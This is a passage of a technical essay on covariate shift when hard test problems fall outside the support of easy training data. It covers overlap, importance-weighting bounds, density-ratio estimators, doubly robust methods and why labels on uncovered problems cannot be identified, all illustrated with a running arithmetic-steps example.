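# Covariate-shift guarantees when hard problems lie outside the support of easy training data

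## Easy training problems, hard test problems and the meaning of overlap

Covariate shift is a mismatch between the inputs a machine learning model is trained on and the inputs it is later used on, where the correct answer to any given input stays the same. A typical case is a driving system trained on the streets of San Francisco and then used in another city. Statisticians have methods for correcting the mismatch, most of which give more weight to the training examples that are common in later use. These methods depend on a condition called overlap, which requires that every kind of input that occurs in use had some chance of occurring in training.

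The condition fails outright when all the training problems are easy and some of the test problems are hard. Developers of language models face this case because people can label easy problems reliably but often cannot label hard ones.

### Why the labels stop at easy problems

A label is the answer recorded as correct for a training problem. Labels for hard problems are expensive, and many are wrong. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of physics questions that have objective answers but are so specialised that people who have or are pursuing a doctorate can get as many as 40% of them wrong.

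Even carefully vetted benchmarks, the sets of questions on which developers test models, have the same trouble. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, from the research institute Epoch AI, expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in its FrontierMath benchmark, and a typical one takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours. In June 2026 the institute addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in many disciplines. They accepted 668 questions unchanged and repaired 1,143. For the other 689, they could not establish whether the question and answer were sound. These figures count unclear questions as well as wrong answers, so the share of wrong labels is smaller than they suggest, but unclear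 questions are not much use for training either.

Money can help only to a limited extent, because the supply of research mathematicians is limited. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) notes that FrontierMath's few hundred problems reportedly took them months. Making familiar problems longer or more complex is not an easy alternative, since according to the same paper this often adds ambiguity faster than real difficulty.

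Formal mathematics is an exception, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in the language Lean, however hard the proof was to find. Epoch AI uses such a checker for a set of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each problem still has to be translated into Lean correctly, and Epoch AI, which used AI to translate 18 of the statements, warns that errors may remain.

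One hope is that a model trained only on labelled easy problems will also perform well on hard ones. Researchers call this easy-to-hard generalization. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual setup, in which developers have labelled easy problems, unlabelled hard ones, and a language model pretrained on a large body of text. In experiments, researchers hold back labels for some hard problems and use them to grade the result. For tasks beyond human ability, they would have no such labels.

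Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, see this as the central weakness of the plan. They consider AI agents that would do safety research, including work on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One of the two remedies they discuss is training the agents on related tasks that people can check, but they note that nobody can directly measure how well this worked without being able to grade the real task. Experiments on hard problems with known answers have had mixed results. For problems that nobody can grade, developers would want a guarantee, meaning a statement about the error that follows from assumptions they can state and debate.

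### A running example and the basic terms

Suppose a model is trained on arithmetic word problems that need between 1 and 5 steps, where a step is one operation, such as adding two prices. The training data stops at five steps because the human labelers are reliable only up to that length, and it contains equal numbers of problems of each length. Users ask problems of 1 to 10 steps, with each length equally common. Problems with the same number of steps come from the same pool in training and in use. The trained model's true error rate on the problems with 1 to 5 steps is 4%, so sampling error plays no part.

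The numbers are invented, but the split is realistic. In GSM8k, a collection of school math problems, Hase and colleagues classify problems with 2 or 3 solution steps as easy and those with 6 to 11 as hard.

The *source distribution* is the distribution of the labelled training problems, and the *target distribution* is the distribution of the problems on which people will use the model. Their probabilities for an input x are pₛ(x) and pₜ(x). In the example, x can stand for the number of steps, because the two distributions differ only in that. Then pₛ(3) = 0.2 and pₜ(3) = 0.1, while pₛ(8) = 0 and pₜ(8) = 0.1. A language model's earlier training probably included hard problems, but the source distribution covers only the labelled training problems.

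*Covariate shift* means that pₛ(x) and pₜ(x) differ while the labelling rule does not. With y for the label, the condition reads

pₛ(y | x) = pₜ(y | x).

Under covariate shift, the mix of problems changes between training and test, but the correct answer to each problem stays the same. If the answer to a three-step problem is 42 in the training set, it is still 42 when a user asks. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) credits this definition to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) studies unsupervised domain adaptation, in which source problems are labelled and target problems are not. The easy-to-hard setting is the same, except that it also specifies that the source problems are easy and the target problems are hard.

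A predictor h turns an input into an answer, and a loss function measures how wrong that answer is. The *risk* of h is its expected loss. The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the risk equals the error rate. In the example, the source risk is Rₛ(h) = 0.04. The *hypothesis class* is the set of predictors a learner can choose from. It might be all straight lines ax + b when the task is to predict one number from another. For a neural network, it is every function the network can compute under some setting of its weights.

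The *support* of a distribution is the set of inputs to which it gives positive probability, or positive density if the inputs are continuous. In the example, the source support is the problems with 1 to 5 steps, and the target support is the problems with 1 to 10 steps. Support depends on the distribution, not on the sample drawn from it. Most of the four-step problems that users ask never appeared word for word in training, but they are in the source support because the process that produced the training problems could have produced them, whereas it could not have produced an eight-step problem.

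*Overlap* holds when every region with target probability also has source probability. Mathematicians say that the target distribution is absolutely continuous with respect to the source distribution and write Pₜ ≪ Pₛ. Spelled out, for every set A of inputs,

if Pₛ(A) = 0, then Pₜ(A) = 0.

The definition is stated for sets because a single point has probability zero under any continuous distribution. In the example, let A be the problems of 6 to 10 steps. Then Pₛ(A) = 0 and Pₜ(A) = 0.5, so overlap fails, and the *uncovered mass*, the share of target probability that falls where the source has none, is 0.5. Overlap requires the source to cover the target, but not the reverse, so a model trained on problems of 1 to 10 steps has full overlap when its users ask about problems of 1 to 5 steps.

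The *density ratio*, or importance weight, is w(x) = pₜ(x) / pₛ(x). For a three-step problem it is 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5, because such problems are half as common in use as in training. Importance weighting multiplies each training loss by this ratio so that the source sample can be used to estimate the average loss on the target distribution. For an eight-step problem the ratio would be 0.1 / 0, which is undefined, and the training data contain no eight-step problems whose losses could be weighted.

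| Steps | Source probability, per step count | Target probability, per step count | Density ratio | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4% on average |
| 6 to 10 | 0 | 0.1 | undefined | u, unknown |

Half of the target problems are covered and half are not, so with u for the error rate on the uncovered half the target risk is

Rₜ(h) = 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × u = 0.02 + 0.5u.

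Some results need more than overlap. Johansson and colleagues require pₛ(x) to be at least some fixed ε > 0 wherever the target has support. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (2017) explains that another version, strict overlap, is equivalent to a bound on the density ratio. Two normal distributions with different means overlap because both have positive density everywhere, but the ratio between their densities grows without limit in the tails. For normal distributions in one dimension, strict overlap holds only when the two are identical.

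### Three ways out of the support

"Harder" covers several different departures from the training data, and a condition that is plausible for one of them may be absurd for another.

A problem can be harder because it needs more steps, each of a kind found in the training problems. Its text is usually longer too. The running example is of this kind, and *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) describes easy-to-hard generalization in the same way, as the same procedure at greater complexity, for instance training on three-step plans and testing on five-step plans. The paper distinguishes this from a change in the form in which a procedure appears, which can put a problem outside the support without making it harder for a person.

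Composition can also get deeper without the problem getting longer. The expressions (8 − 3) × (6 − 2) and 8 − (3 × (6 − 2)) contain the same four numbers and the same three operations, but the second has one pair of brackets inside another. If no training expression has nested brackets, the second expression lies outside the support even though every part of it is familiar.

Hard problems may also contain new content. "What is 7 × 8, minus 5?" and "What is the remainder when 7 × 8 is divided by 5?" are about equally long and take two steps each, but a training set without remainders does not cover the second question. Moving from high-school to college questions is largely a shift of this kind. Hase and colleagues measure hardness by question length, number of reasoning steps and required level of education, among other things, and these three measures correspond roughly to the three cases.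 Real shifts mix the cases. A college physics problem, for example, may be longer, require more reasoning steps and use many terms that no school problem contains.

None of these measures determines what is hard for a model. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) estimated the difficulty of benchmark questions from the answers of thousands of language models and compared it with human measures. The rank correlation between their estimates and the number of reasoning steps, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, was 0.49 on GSM8k but −0.08 on MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems. Overlap does not depend on difficulty. An eight-step problem is uncovered because the source could not have produced it, whether or not it is difficult for the model. The definitions do not require u to be larger than 4%, and it could even be smaller.

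### Structural and practical violations

If the labelling team is told to discard every problem of more than five steps, the source probability of those problems is exactly zero, and the violation of overlap is *structural*. If the team instead labels whatever it draws from a large pool in which one problem in a thousand has 6 to 10 steps, the probability is positive but tiny. The violation is then *practical*, meaning that overlap formally holds but samples contain few or no hard problems. If the hard problems are spread evenly over the five step counts, each count has source probability 0.0002 and a density ratio of 0.1 / 0.0002 = 500.

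The distinction comes from causal inference, the study of the effects of treatments, where overlap is also called positivity. It requires every kind of patient to have some chance of receiving the treatment and some chance of not receiving it. Susmann, McClean and Díaz (2025) explain in *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* that if one group of patients can never get a drug, the usual assumptions no longer identify the drug's average effect in the whole population. A quantity is *identified* if the available distributions and the assumptions determine its value, which doesn't depend on the amount of data. If the group rarely gets the drug, the average effect is still identified, but estimates of it typically have very large variance.

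Larger samples therefore help only with practical violations. *Studying continuous, time-varying, and/or complex exposures using longitudinal modified treatment policies* (2023) notes that a structural violation does not improve even with an infinite sample, whereas a practical one can come from chance or a small dataset. *Positivity* (2022) calls the two types deterministic and stochastic, and ties stochastic violations to the sample size and the number of different patterns the sample has to cover. *Feasible Dose-Response Curves for Continuous Treatments Under Positivity Violations* (2025) makes a finer distinction, between probabilities close to zero and samples that happen to represent a possible case poorly. Both count as practical violations because both leave the analyst with too little data in the same region.

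A dataset alone may not show whether its violation is practical or structural. If one problem in a thousand is hard, a random sample of 500 contains no hard problems about 61% of the time (0.999 to the power of 500), and it then looks just like a sample from the team that discards them. A sample of 10,000 would contain about ten hard problems in the practical case and none in the structural one. With small samples, telling the two apart requires knowing how the team collected its problems. In the running example the cutoff is a rule, so the violation is structural.

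### Correct labels and an unchanged rule

Even with good coverage, training on easy problems can fail if the labels are wrong or the rule behind them changes. For example, if the training answers round prices to whole euros but users expect cents, the same problem has two different correct answers.

We can set these troubles aside by assuming that every source label is correct and that a single labelling rule holds for all problems, easy and hard. The assumption of correct labels also separates this setting from weak-to-strong generalization. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) studies a strong model that learns from the labels of a weaker one, where the weaker model stands in for human supervisors who are less capable than the strong model. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) distinguishes the two settings by the human supervision on hard tasks, which may be available but unreliable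 in the weak-to-strong case and may be missing altogether in the easy-to-hard case.

An eight-step problem therefore has a correct answer, determined by the same rule that produced the training labels, but nobody has supplied it. The source risk is 4%, the uncovered mass is 0.5, and the only unknown in the target risk is u. Which statements about hard problems still hold when overlap fails?

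## What importance weighting guarantees and where it uses overlap

Importance weighting estimates the target risk from labelled source problems alone. The estimate is correct on average for any predictor chosen in advance, provided that overlap holds. Otherwise, it leaves out the target problems that the source doesn't cover, and nothing in the result shows that they are missing.

### The identity and the step that needs overlap

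Let ℓ(x) be the expected loss of a predictor h on input x. In the running example, ℓ(3) is the model's error rate on three-step problems. Covariate shift leaves the labelling rule unchanged, so ℓ(x) is the same function under both distributions. The sums below run over all inputs and become integrals if the inputs are continuous.

| Expression | Reason |
|---|---|
| Rₜ(h) = Σ pₜ(x) ℓ(x) | Definition of the target risk |
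| = Σ pₛ(x) · [pₜ(x) / pₛ(x)] · ℓ(x) | Multiply and divide by pₛ(x): this step needs overlap |
| = Σ pₛ(x) w(x) ℓ(x) | Definition of the density ratio w(x) |
| = Eₛ[w(x) ℓ(x)] | The sum is an average over the source distribution |

Multiplying and dividing by pₛ(x) changes nothing where pₛ(x) is positive. Overlap is the assumption that no input has pₛ(x) = 0 and pₜ(x) > 0, since this step would divide by zero there.

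As an example of the identity, suppose for now that users ask only problems of one to five steps, with half of the problems at five steps and the rest split equally among the four shorter lengths. Suppose also that the model's 4% average error comes from error rates of 2%, 3%, 4%, 5% and 6% on problems of one to five steps, respectively. Five-step problems get weight 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5, and the others get 0.125 / 0.2 = 0.625. The weighted source error is 0.2 × (0.625 × 14% + 2.5 × 6%) = 4.75%, which is also the error rate that users see.

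Shimodaira (2000) applied this correction to covariate shift in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. Kimura and Hino trace the underlying idea to importance sampling, a method for computing averages under one distribution with samples from another, and cite work from 1951.

Liu and Ziebart (2017), in *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views*, state next to the identity that every input with positive test probability must have positive training probability. Kimura and Hino's survey omits this overlap condition from its derivation, where it is easy to miss because the derivation starts from the weighted source loss and works towards the target risk. In that direction pₛ(x) cancels, and no division by zero appears. But the remaining sum covers only the source support, so equating it with the full target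 risk requires overlap.

### How large a sample weighting needs

The identity is about exact averages, whereas a developer has a finite sample. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, worked out how far the weighted average loss on n examples can be from the target risk when the weights are known. The answer depends mainly on the second moment of the weights, D = Eₛ[w(x)²]. If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and no weight exceeds M, then for a predictor chosen in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ,

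Rₜ(h) ≤ R̂(h) + 2M ln(1/δ) / (3n) + √(2D ln(1/δ) / n),

where R̂(h) is the weighted average loss on the sample.

In the previous section's example of a practical violation, one problem in a thousand in the labelling pool has 6 to 10 steps. Hard problems have weight 500, and D is about 250. At 95% confidence, 10,000 labelled examples leave a margin of about 0.49 above the weighted error, which is almost useless for an error rate. A million examples reduce the margin to 0.04.

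Cortes and colleagues also cover weights with no upper limit, provided D is finite. Their margin then shrinks in proportion to n^(−3/8), somewhat more slowly than the usual n^(−1/2). They tested this condition in a simulation where both source and target were mixtures of normal distributions, so overlap held throughout. When the source's standard deviation was 0.75 times the target's, D was finite and learning succeeded fairly quickly. When it was 0.3 times the target's, D was infinite and the error was still close to 50% with 5,000 training points, because a few points far from the centre had weights so large that they determined which classifier was chosen.

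Later work relaxes the conditions on the size of the weights but still requires overlap. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026), for instance, allows arbitrarily large ratios but defines the ratio as the derivative of the target distribution with respect to the source, which exists only under overlap.

A finite D guarantees overlap only if D is computed as the average of w(x) over the target. Under overlap, this equals the average of w(x)² over the source. In the running example, the average over the target is infinite, because w(x) has a zero denominator for half of the target problems, but the average over the source is 0.5² = 0.25, because every training problem has weight 0.5. A developer who puts 0.25 into the bound, with 10,000 examples, will conclude that the target risk is at most about 0.03, when it could be as high as 0.52.

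### Four relations between the supports

In weighted training, the objective to minimise is J(h) = Eₛ[w(x) ℓ(x)]. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, distinguish four ways the training and test supports can relate and prove what J(h) equals in each. They define the supports over pairs of inputs and labels, but under covariate shift comparing the inputs is enough. The table gives a version of the running example for each case. In every version, the step counts that occur in training are equally common, as are those that occur in use.

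| Relation | Steps in training | Steps in use | Weighted objective | Mean of true weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports match | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 | equals the target risk | 1 |
| Source wider | 1 to 10 | 1 to 5 | equals the target risk | 1 |
| Target wider | 1 to 5 | 1 to 10 | below the target risk | 0.5 |
| Partial overlap | 1 to 5 | 3 to 10 | below the target risk | 0.375 |

The proof for the two uncovered cases is short. J(h) is an average over source problems, so only inputs in the source support contribute to it. On those inputs pₛ(x) cancels, and J(h) equals the part of the target risk that comes from covered problems:

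Rₜ(h) = J(h) + Σ pₜ(x) ℓ(x), summed over the uncovered inputs.

If the loss is always positive, the extra sum is positive, and J(h) < Rₜ(h) for every predictor h. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, meets this condition if the model never gives any answer a probability of 1. The 0-1 loss can be zero, so for error rates the inequality is J(h) ≤ Rₜ(h), with equality only if the model makes no errors on the uncovered problems.

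In the running example, J(h) = 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02. The target risk is 0.02 + 0.5u, which is 0.02 if the model solves every hard problem and 0.52 if it solves none. The weighted objective is 0.02 for every value of u.

Weighting doesn't change the trained model here either, because all the training problems have the same weight, and multiplying every loss by 0.5 doesn't change which predictor is best. Fang and colleagues make the same point about any shift that consists only of missing support, where the true weight is a constant equal to the share of the target that the training data's support covers.

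An objective that is too low can still lead to a good predictor, but not always, and Fang and colleagues give an example of each case. The test inputs fill a two-by-two grid of squares. Both examples use the same training distribution, which covers only the two left squares, the upper one red and the lower one blue. If the right-hand squares have the same colours as their neighbours, a classifier trained with weights extends its horizontal boundary to the right and does very well. If the right-hand colours are swapped, the same boundary gets half of the test points wrong. Fang and colleagues' remedy, generalized importance weighting, requires some labelled examples from the region the training data don't cover.

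Choosing between models has the same problem. Cross-validation estimates a model's error by testing it on labelled examples held out from training, and a common correction for covariate shift multiplies each held-out loss by its importance weight. Suppose two models both have a 4% error rate on easy problems, but one has u = 10% and the other has u = 90%. Their target risks are 0.07 and 0.47, but weighted cross-validation gives both a score of about 0.02. Kimura and Hino mention experiments from 2016 in which various weighted estimates consistently fell below the true error. A support gap tends to lower the estimates, though finite samples and badly estimated weights can too.

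### The mean weight as a check

The true weights do contain evidence of the gap. Their mean under the source distribution is

Eₛ[w(x)] = Σ pₛ(x) · pₜ(x) / pₛ(x) = Pₜ(source support),

where the sum runs over the source support. The mean weight is therefore the covered share of the target, or 1 minus the uncovered mass. Cortes and colleagues list Eₛ[w(x)] = 1 among the basic properties of the weights, which is correct under overlap. In the running example the mean is 0.5, so a developer who knows the true weights need only average them over the training sample to find that half of the target is missing.

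Even with true weights, a low sample mean does not distinguish a practical violation from a structural one. In the practical violation above, the exact mean weight is 1, but half of that comes from the rare problems with weight 500. A small sample that misses them has a mean weight of about 0.5.

Normalising the weights, a common way of stabilising them, removes the evidence that some target problems lie outside the training support. It divides each weight by the sum of all the weights, which amounts to forcing their mean to 1. In the running example, every weight rises from 0.5 to 1, and the estimated target risk rises from 2% to 4%. The estimate for all problems is then the model's error rate on easy problems.

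Statistical tests for whether two samples come from the same distribution aren't much help for detecting a change of support. Fang and colleagues point out that such tests must come out positive whenever there is any distribution shift, whether or not the support changes.

### What density-ratio estimators return

Developers rarely know the true weights, so they usually estimate them from the source inputs and the unlabelled target inputs. The estimators behave differently when overlap fails, and some make the mean-weight check impossible.

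The Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP) is a standard way to estimate the weights. In *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008) model the density ratio as a sum of simple non-negative functions and choose the coefficients that maximize the average log weight on the target inputs. The weights would grow without limit under this objective alone, so KLIEP requires their mean over the source sample to be 1, because the estimated weight times the source density should be a probability density and integrate to 1. The constraint is valid under overlap, and the paper assumes that the source density is positive at every input. *Density Ratio Estimation with Stein Displacement Fields* (2026) still presents KLIEP with the same constraint.

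If KLIEP can assign a separate weight to each step count in the running example, it gives every easy problem a weight of 1, twice the true value. The constraint involves only training problems, so nothing limits the weights for 6 to 10 steps, and the score keeps improving without limit as they increase. In practice, smooth functions or an upper bound keep these weights finite, but their size then depends on which functions or bound is chosen. In every case, the mean weight over the training sample is 1, as it would be with full overlap.

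Kernel mean matching instead finds weights for the source problems that bring their weighted average features close to those of the target sample. The usual implementation also keeps the mean weight close to 1. In the simplest version, the only feature is the number of steps. The target problems average 5.5 steps, but the source problems have only 1 to 5, so no weights with a mean of 1 can match that average. The closest match puts all the weight on five-step problems, so the estimated target risk is the error rate on those problems. Richer features can make the weights less extreme, but, as Sugiyama and colleagues note, the method produces weights only at the training inputs, so it has no weight for an eight-step problem.

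Classifier-based methods train a model to tell source inputs from target inputs. With equal numbers of each, the estimated ratio is c(x) / (1 − c(x)), where c(x) is the classifier's probability that x came from the target. A perfect classifier gives c = 1/3 for every easy problem, which yields the correct weight of 0.5, and c = 1 for every hard problem, which yields an infinite ratio. The mean weight over the training sample is then 0.5, which correctly indicates that half the target lies outside the training support. Real classifiers are rarely this good. A logistic regression that uses only the number of steps must fit a smooth curve, so its weights rise from about 0.2 at one step to 1.5 at five steps and 17 at ten. Their mean over the training problems is 0.74, which understates the gap.

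The table compares the methods on the running example with unlimited data, using the error rates of 2% to 6% from above.

| Method | Weights for 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 steps | Mean weight | Estimated target risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| True ratio, or a perfect classifier | 0.5 for all | 0.5 | 2% |
| KLIEP, one weight per step count | 1 for all | 1 | 4% |
| Mean matching on the number of steps | 0, 0, 0, 0, 5 | 1 | 6% |
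| Logistic regression on the number of steps | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 1.0, 1.5 | 0.74 | 3.6% |

The true value is 2% + 0.5u, and none of the estimates depends on u.

Other estimators have similar problems. Least-squares methods fit the ratio by regression and need not force its mean to be 1, so they can in principle recover the weight of 0.5. But according to *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026), the least-squares result outside the source support is extrapolation rather than estimation, even though the objective remains well defined. The survey also says that a classifier's score can be trusted as a ratio only after separate calibration checks. Even when overlap holds, estimation error can move the mean away from 1. *Density Ratio Estimation with Conditional Probability Paths* (2025) notes that models built from estimated ratios are correctly normalised only with infinite samples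 and perfect optimisation.

One popular repair is the relative density ratio, which always exists because it divides the target density by a mixture of the source and target densities. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) uses an equal mixture, which covers the target by construction and keeps the ratio at or below 2. In the running example, the relative ratio is 0.1 / 0.15 ≈ 0.67 for easy step counts and 0.1 / 0.05 = 2 for hard ones. However, estimating the target risk with these ratios requires labelled problems drawn from the mixture. A quarter of those would be hard, and the training data has no labels for hard problems.

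### When weighting is unnecessary

Even with overlap, weighting helps only if the model is misspecified, meaning that the hypothesis class is too limited to contain the correct predictor. Suppose the true relation is y = x², the class contains only straight lines, and the training inputs are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, equally common. The line with the smallest mean squared error is y = 6x − 7. If users ask only about 3, 4 and 5, equally often, the best line is about y = 8x − 15.3, and weighted training finds it. If the class also contains quadratic functions, training finds y = x² with or without weights, because that predictor is best for every mix of inputs.

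Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives the general argument and credits the original analysis to Shimodaira. When the loss is the negative log-likelihood, the true model has the smallest expected loss at each input, so it also has the smallest average loss under any distribution of inputs. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, extend the analysis to kernel ridge regression, a flexible method for fitting curves. If the class contains the true function, the fitted function approaches it whatever the weights. Otherwise, it approaches the best approximation for the weighted distribution, and only the correct weights make that the best approximation for the target. In simulations in *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025), unweighted training sometimes did better than weighted training even when the true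 ratio was known.

Gogolashvili and colleagues assume overlap for this result, but Tian's argument doesn't use that assumption. When the training data contains no hard problems, the true model still minimises the source risk, but other models may minimise it too. A flexible class contains many functions that agree on problems of 1 to 5 steps and disagree on longer ones, and they all have the same source risk.

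Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, give conditions under which the easy data single out one model. They study classes with a fixed number of parameters d that contain the true model, and fit them by ordinary, unweighted maximum likelihood. For large enough samples the excess risk, meaning the target risk above that of the true model, is with high probability at most a constant times

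Tr(Iₜ Iₛ⁻¹) · ln(d/δ) / n.

Here Iₛ and Iₜ are the Fisher information matrices of the source and the target, which measure how precisely data from each distribution determine the parameters, and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The bound contains no density ratio. Instead of overlap, it requires that the source data determine every parameter, because otherwise Iₛ⁻¹ does not exist. They also prove that no other method can do better by more than a constant factor.

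Suppose a model predicts the length of a solution from the number of steps. The training data cover 1 to 5 steps, and users need predictions for 1 to 10. If the true relation is a straight line and the class contains all straight lines, the trace is 8.25, compared with 2 when source and target are the same, so the same guarantee requires about four times as many examples. If the class contains all quadratic functions, the trace is about 157 instead of 3, and the guarantee requires about 52 times as many examples. If the class also allows the curve to bend at five steps, no amount of easy data can determine the bend, so Iₛ has no inverse and the guarantee no longer holds.

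Ge and colleagues argue that their setting fits modern practice because very large models can represent almost any true relation. But a class large enough to contain the true relation probably also contains many functions that match it on easy problems and differ from it on hard ones. For misspecified models, they use weighted likelihood, and their guarantee for it requires a bounded density ratio.

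### Doubly robust methods

Lee and Ma (2025), in *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation*, analyse a method that combines weighting with a preliminary guess at the answers. It starts from an estimated density ratio ŵ(x) and a pilot model g(x), both possibly inaccurate. The final model h then minimises the sum of two averages:

- over unlabelled target inputs, (g(x) − h(x))²
- over labelled source examples, ŵ(x) · [(y − h(x))² − (g(x) − h(x))²]

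The target average fits h to the pilot's answers, and the source average corrects for the pilot's mistakes. If the pilot is exactly right, the average of the bracket does not depend on h, so errors in ŵ do no harm. If ŵ is exactly right, the two terms containing g cancel on average by the importance-weighting identity, leaving the ordinary weighted loss. The method is called "doubly robust" because only one of the two estimates needs to be good.

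Lee and Ma prove that, with high probability, the excess target risk is at most four times the product of ŵ's error and g's error, plus terms that depend on the sample sizes and the richness of the hypothesis class. They assume that the class contains the true function and that the density ratio is finite everywhere. They measure both errors over source inputs.

Without overlap, the bound is false. In the running example with squared error loss, suppose ŵ equals the true weight of 0.5 on all easy problems, and the pilot is right on every easy problem but off by 1 on every hard one. Both errors are zero over the source inputs, so their product is zero. The terms containing g cancel for problems of 1 to 5 steps. Problems of 6 to 10 steps have no labelled examples to supply the correction, so minimising the sum makes the final model copy the pilot's wrong answers there. Its excess risk is 0.5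 × 1² = 0.5, however many easy problems people label.

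## Why labels outside the support cannot be identified from data

Very different labelling rules for the hard problems are compatible with exactly the same data, so no method can determine u, the error rate on those problems, from that data. This includes importance weighting and doubly robust training.

### Two labelling rules, one training set

Suppose the labelling rule in the running example is either A or B. Under rule A, the correct answer to every word problem is the ordinary arithmetic answer. Rule B agrees with rule A on problems of up to five steps, but for longer problems its correct answer is the ordinary answer plus 1.

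1. Every labelled problem has 1 to 5 steps, where the two rules agree. Any given training set is therefore equally likely under A and under B.
2. A learner is a procedure that turns data into a predictor. The same data lead to the same predictor or, if the procedure uses random numbers, to the same mix of predictors.
3. On a hard problem the rules give different answers, so no answer is right under both. If u(A) and u(B) are the predictor's error rates on hard problems under the two rules, then u(A) + u(B) ≥ 1.
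4. At least one of these error rates is 0.5 or more. For a model with a 4% error rate on easy problems, the target risk under that rule is at least 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.27.

The worst-case u rises with more candidate rules. If ten rules add 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9 to the ordinary answer, each prediction is right under at most one of them, so u is at least 0.9 under at least one rule. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, gives a version for yes-or-no labels, in which two rules assign opposite labels in a region outside the source distribution's support.

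The argument also works with a more plausible rule than B. Rule C gives the answer that the human labelers would give. The labelers are reliable on problems of up to five steps, so C agrees with A on all the training data. If they get 30% of the longer problems wrong, A and C differ on 30% of the hard problems, so u(A) + u(C) is at least 0.3 and the error rate is at least 15% under one of the two rules.

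The argument is compatible with a trained model getting every hard problem right. If A is the true rule, a model that has learned ordinary arithmetic may do so, and then u = 0, but under B the same model would have u = 1. The training data would look the same under either rule, so u is not identified in the sense of the first section.

Anyone who dismisses rule B is using knowledge that did not come from the training labels. This is legitimate, but the knowledge is an additional assumption that any guarantee relying on it has to include. According to *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023), a guarantee under covariate shift can come from either overlap or a labelling rule whose mathematical form is known in advance.

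The number of different easy problems does not matter either. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) proves that a source with infinitely many possible inputs can still be insufficient if it misses the inputs on which two candidate rules differ. There are infinitely many word problems with at most five steps, and A and B agree on all of them.

### Why unlabelled hard problems do not help

Developers usually have plenty of hard problems without answers. These come from the target distribution of inputs, pₜ(x), which is the same under A and B, so adding them to the training data leaves the data equally likely under both rules, and the rest of the argument follows as before. Developers can learn from the unlabelled problems that half of the target distribution is uncovered, but not what the answers are. Training the model on its own answers to these problems does not distinguish the rules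 either, because those answers depend only on data that are equally likely under both.

Comparing two models runs into the same obstacle. With squared error as the loss and f(x) for the correct answer, the difference in target risk between predictors h and k is

Rₜ(h) − Rₜ(k) = Eₜ[h(x)²] − Eₜ[k(x)²] − 2Eₜ[f(x)(h(x) − k(x))].

Unlabelled problems are enough to estimate the first two terms, but the last one contains f. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) uses this decomposition to study which weak model should supply the labels for a student model. Although its learner knows the whole input distribution and can train any number of students, two different target rules can produce identical observations but different rankings of the students.

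### Close input distributions and a shared rule

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that covariate shift and similar source and target inputs are not enough, even together, to guarantee successful adaptation. The difficulty therefore does not come only from the large gap between easy and hard problems.

They measure distance relative to a hypothesis class. The distance is twice the largest difference between the source and target probabilities of any region on which two predictors in the class can disagree, so it lies between 0 and 2. In their example, the inputs are numbers from 0 to 1, and the class contains the threshold functions, which output 1 below some cutoff and 0 at or above it. For this class, the regions of disagreement are intervals.

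Suppose 200 evenly spaced points alternate between the target and the source, starting with the target. Every source point has label 0 and every target point has label 1.

- Covariate shift holds, because no point belongs to both distributions and so no input has two different labels.
- Any interval contains almost equally many points of each kind, with a difference of at most one. The distance is therefore only 2 × 1/100 = 0.02.
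- A threshold function that fits the source perfectly answers 0 at all 100 source points. It is then wrong on at least 99 of the 100 target points.

Adding points shrinks the distance further and pushes the target error closer to 1. The class contains a perfect predictor for the target, the constant function 1, but the source labels provide no evidence for choosing it.

Covariate shift is a weak assumption here because it only constrains the labels of inputs that occur in both distributions. Ben-David and colleagues add that when there are far more possible inputs than examples, the same input is unlikely to appear in both samples, so almost any pattern of labels is consistent with the assumption. Word problems meet this condition, so even for four-step problems, something besides covariate shift has to connect the answer to one problem with the answers to others.

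### Which pairs of assumptions are enough

Ben-David and colleagues consider three assumptions: covariate shift, a small distance between the input distributions, and the existence of a predictor in the class with low error on both source and target. The table shows what they conclude about each pair.

| Pair of assumptions | Enough for a guarantee? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Small distance and a good joint predictor | Yes, if the class is not too rich | Every predictor in the class has similar source and target errors |
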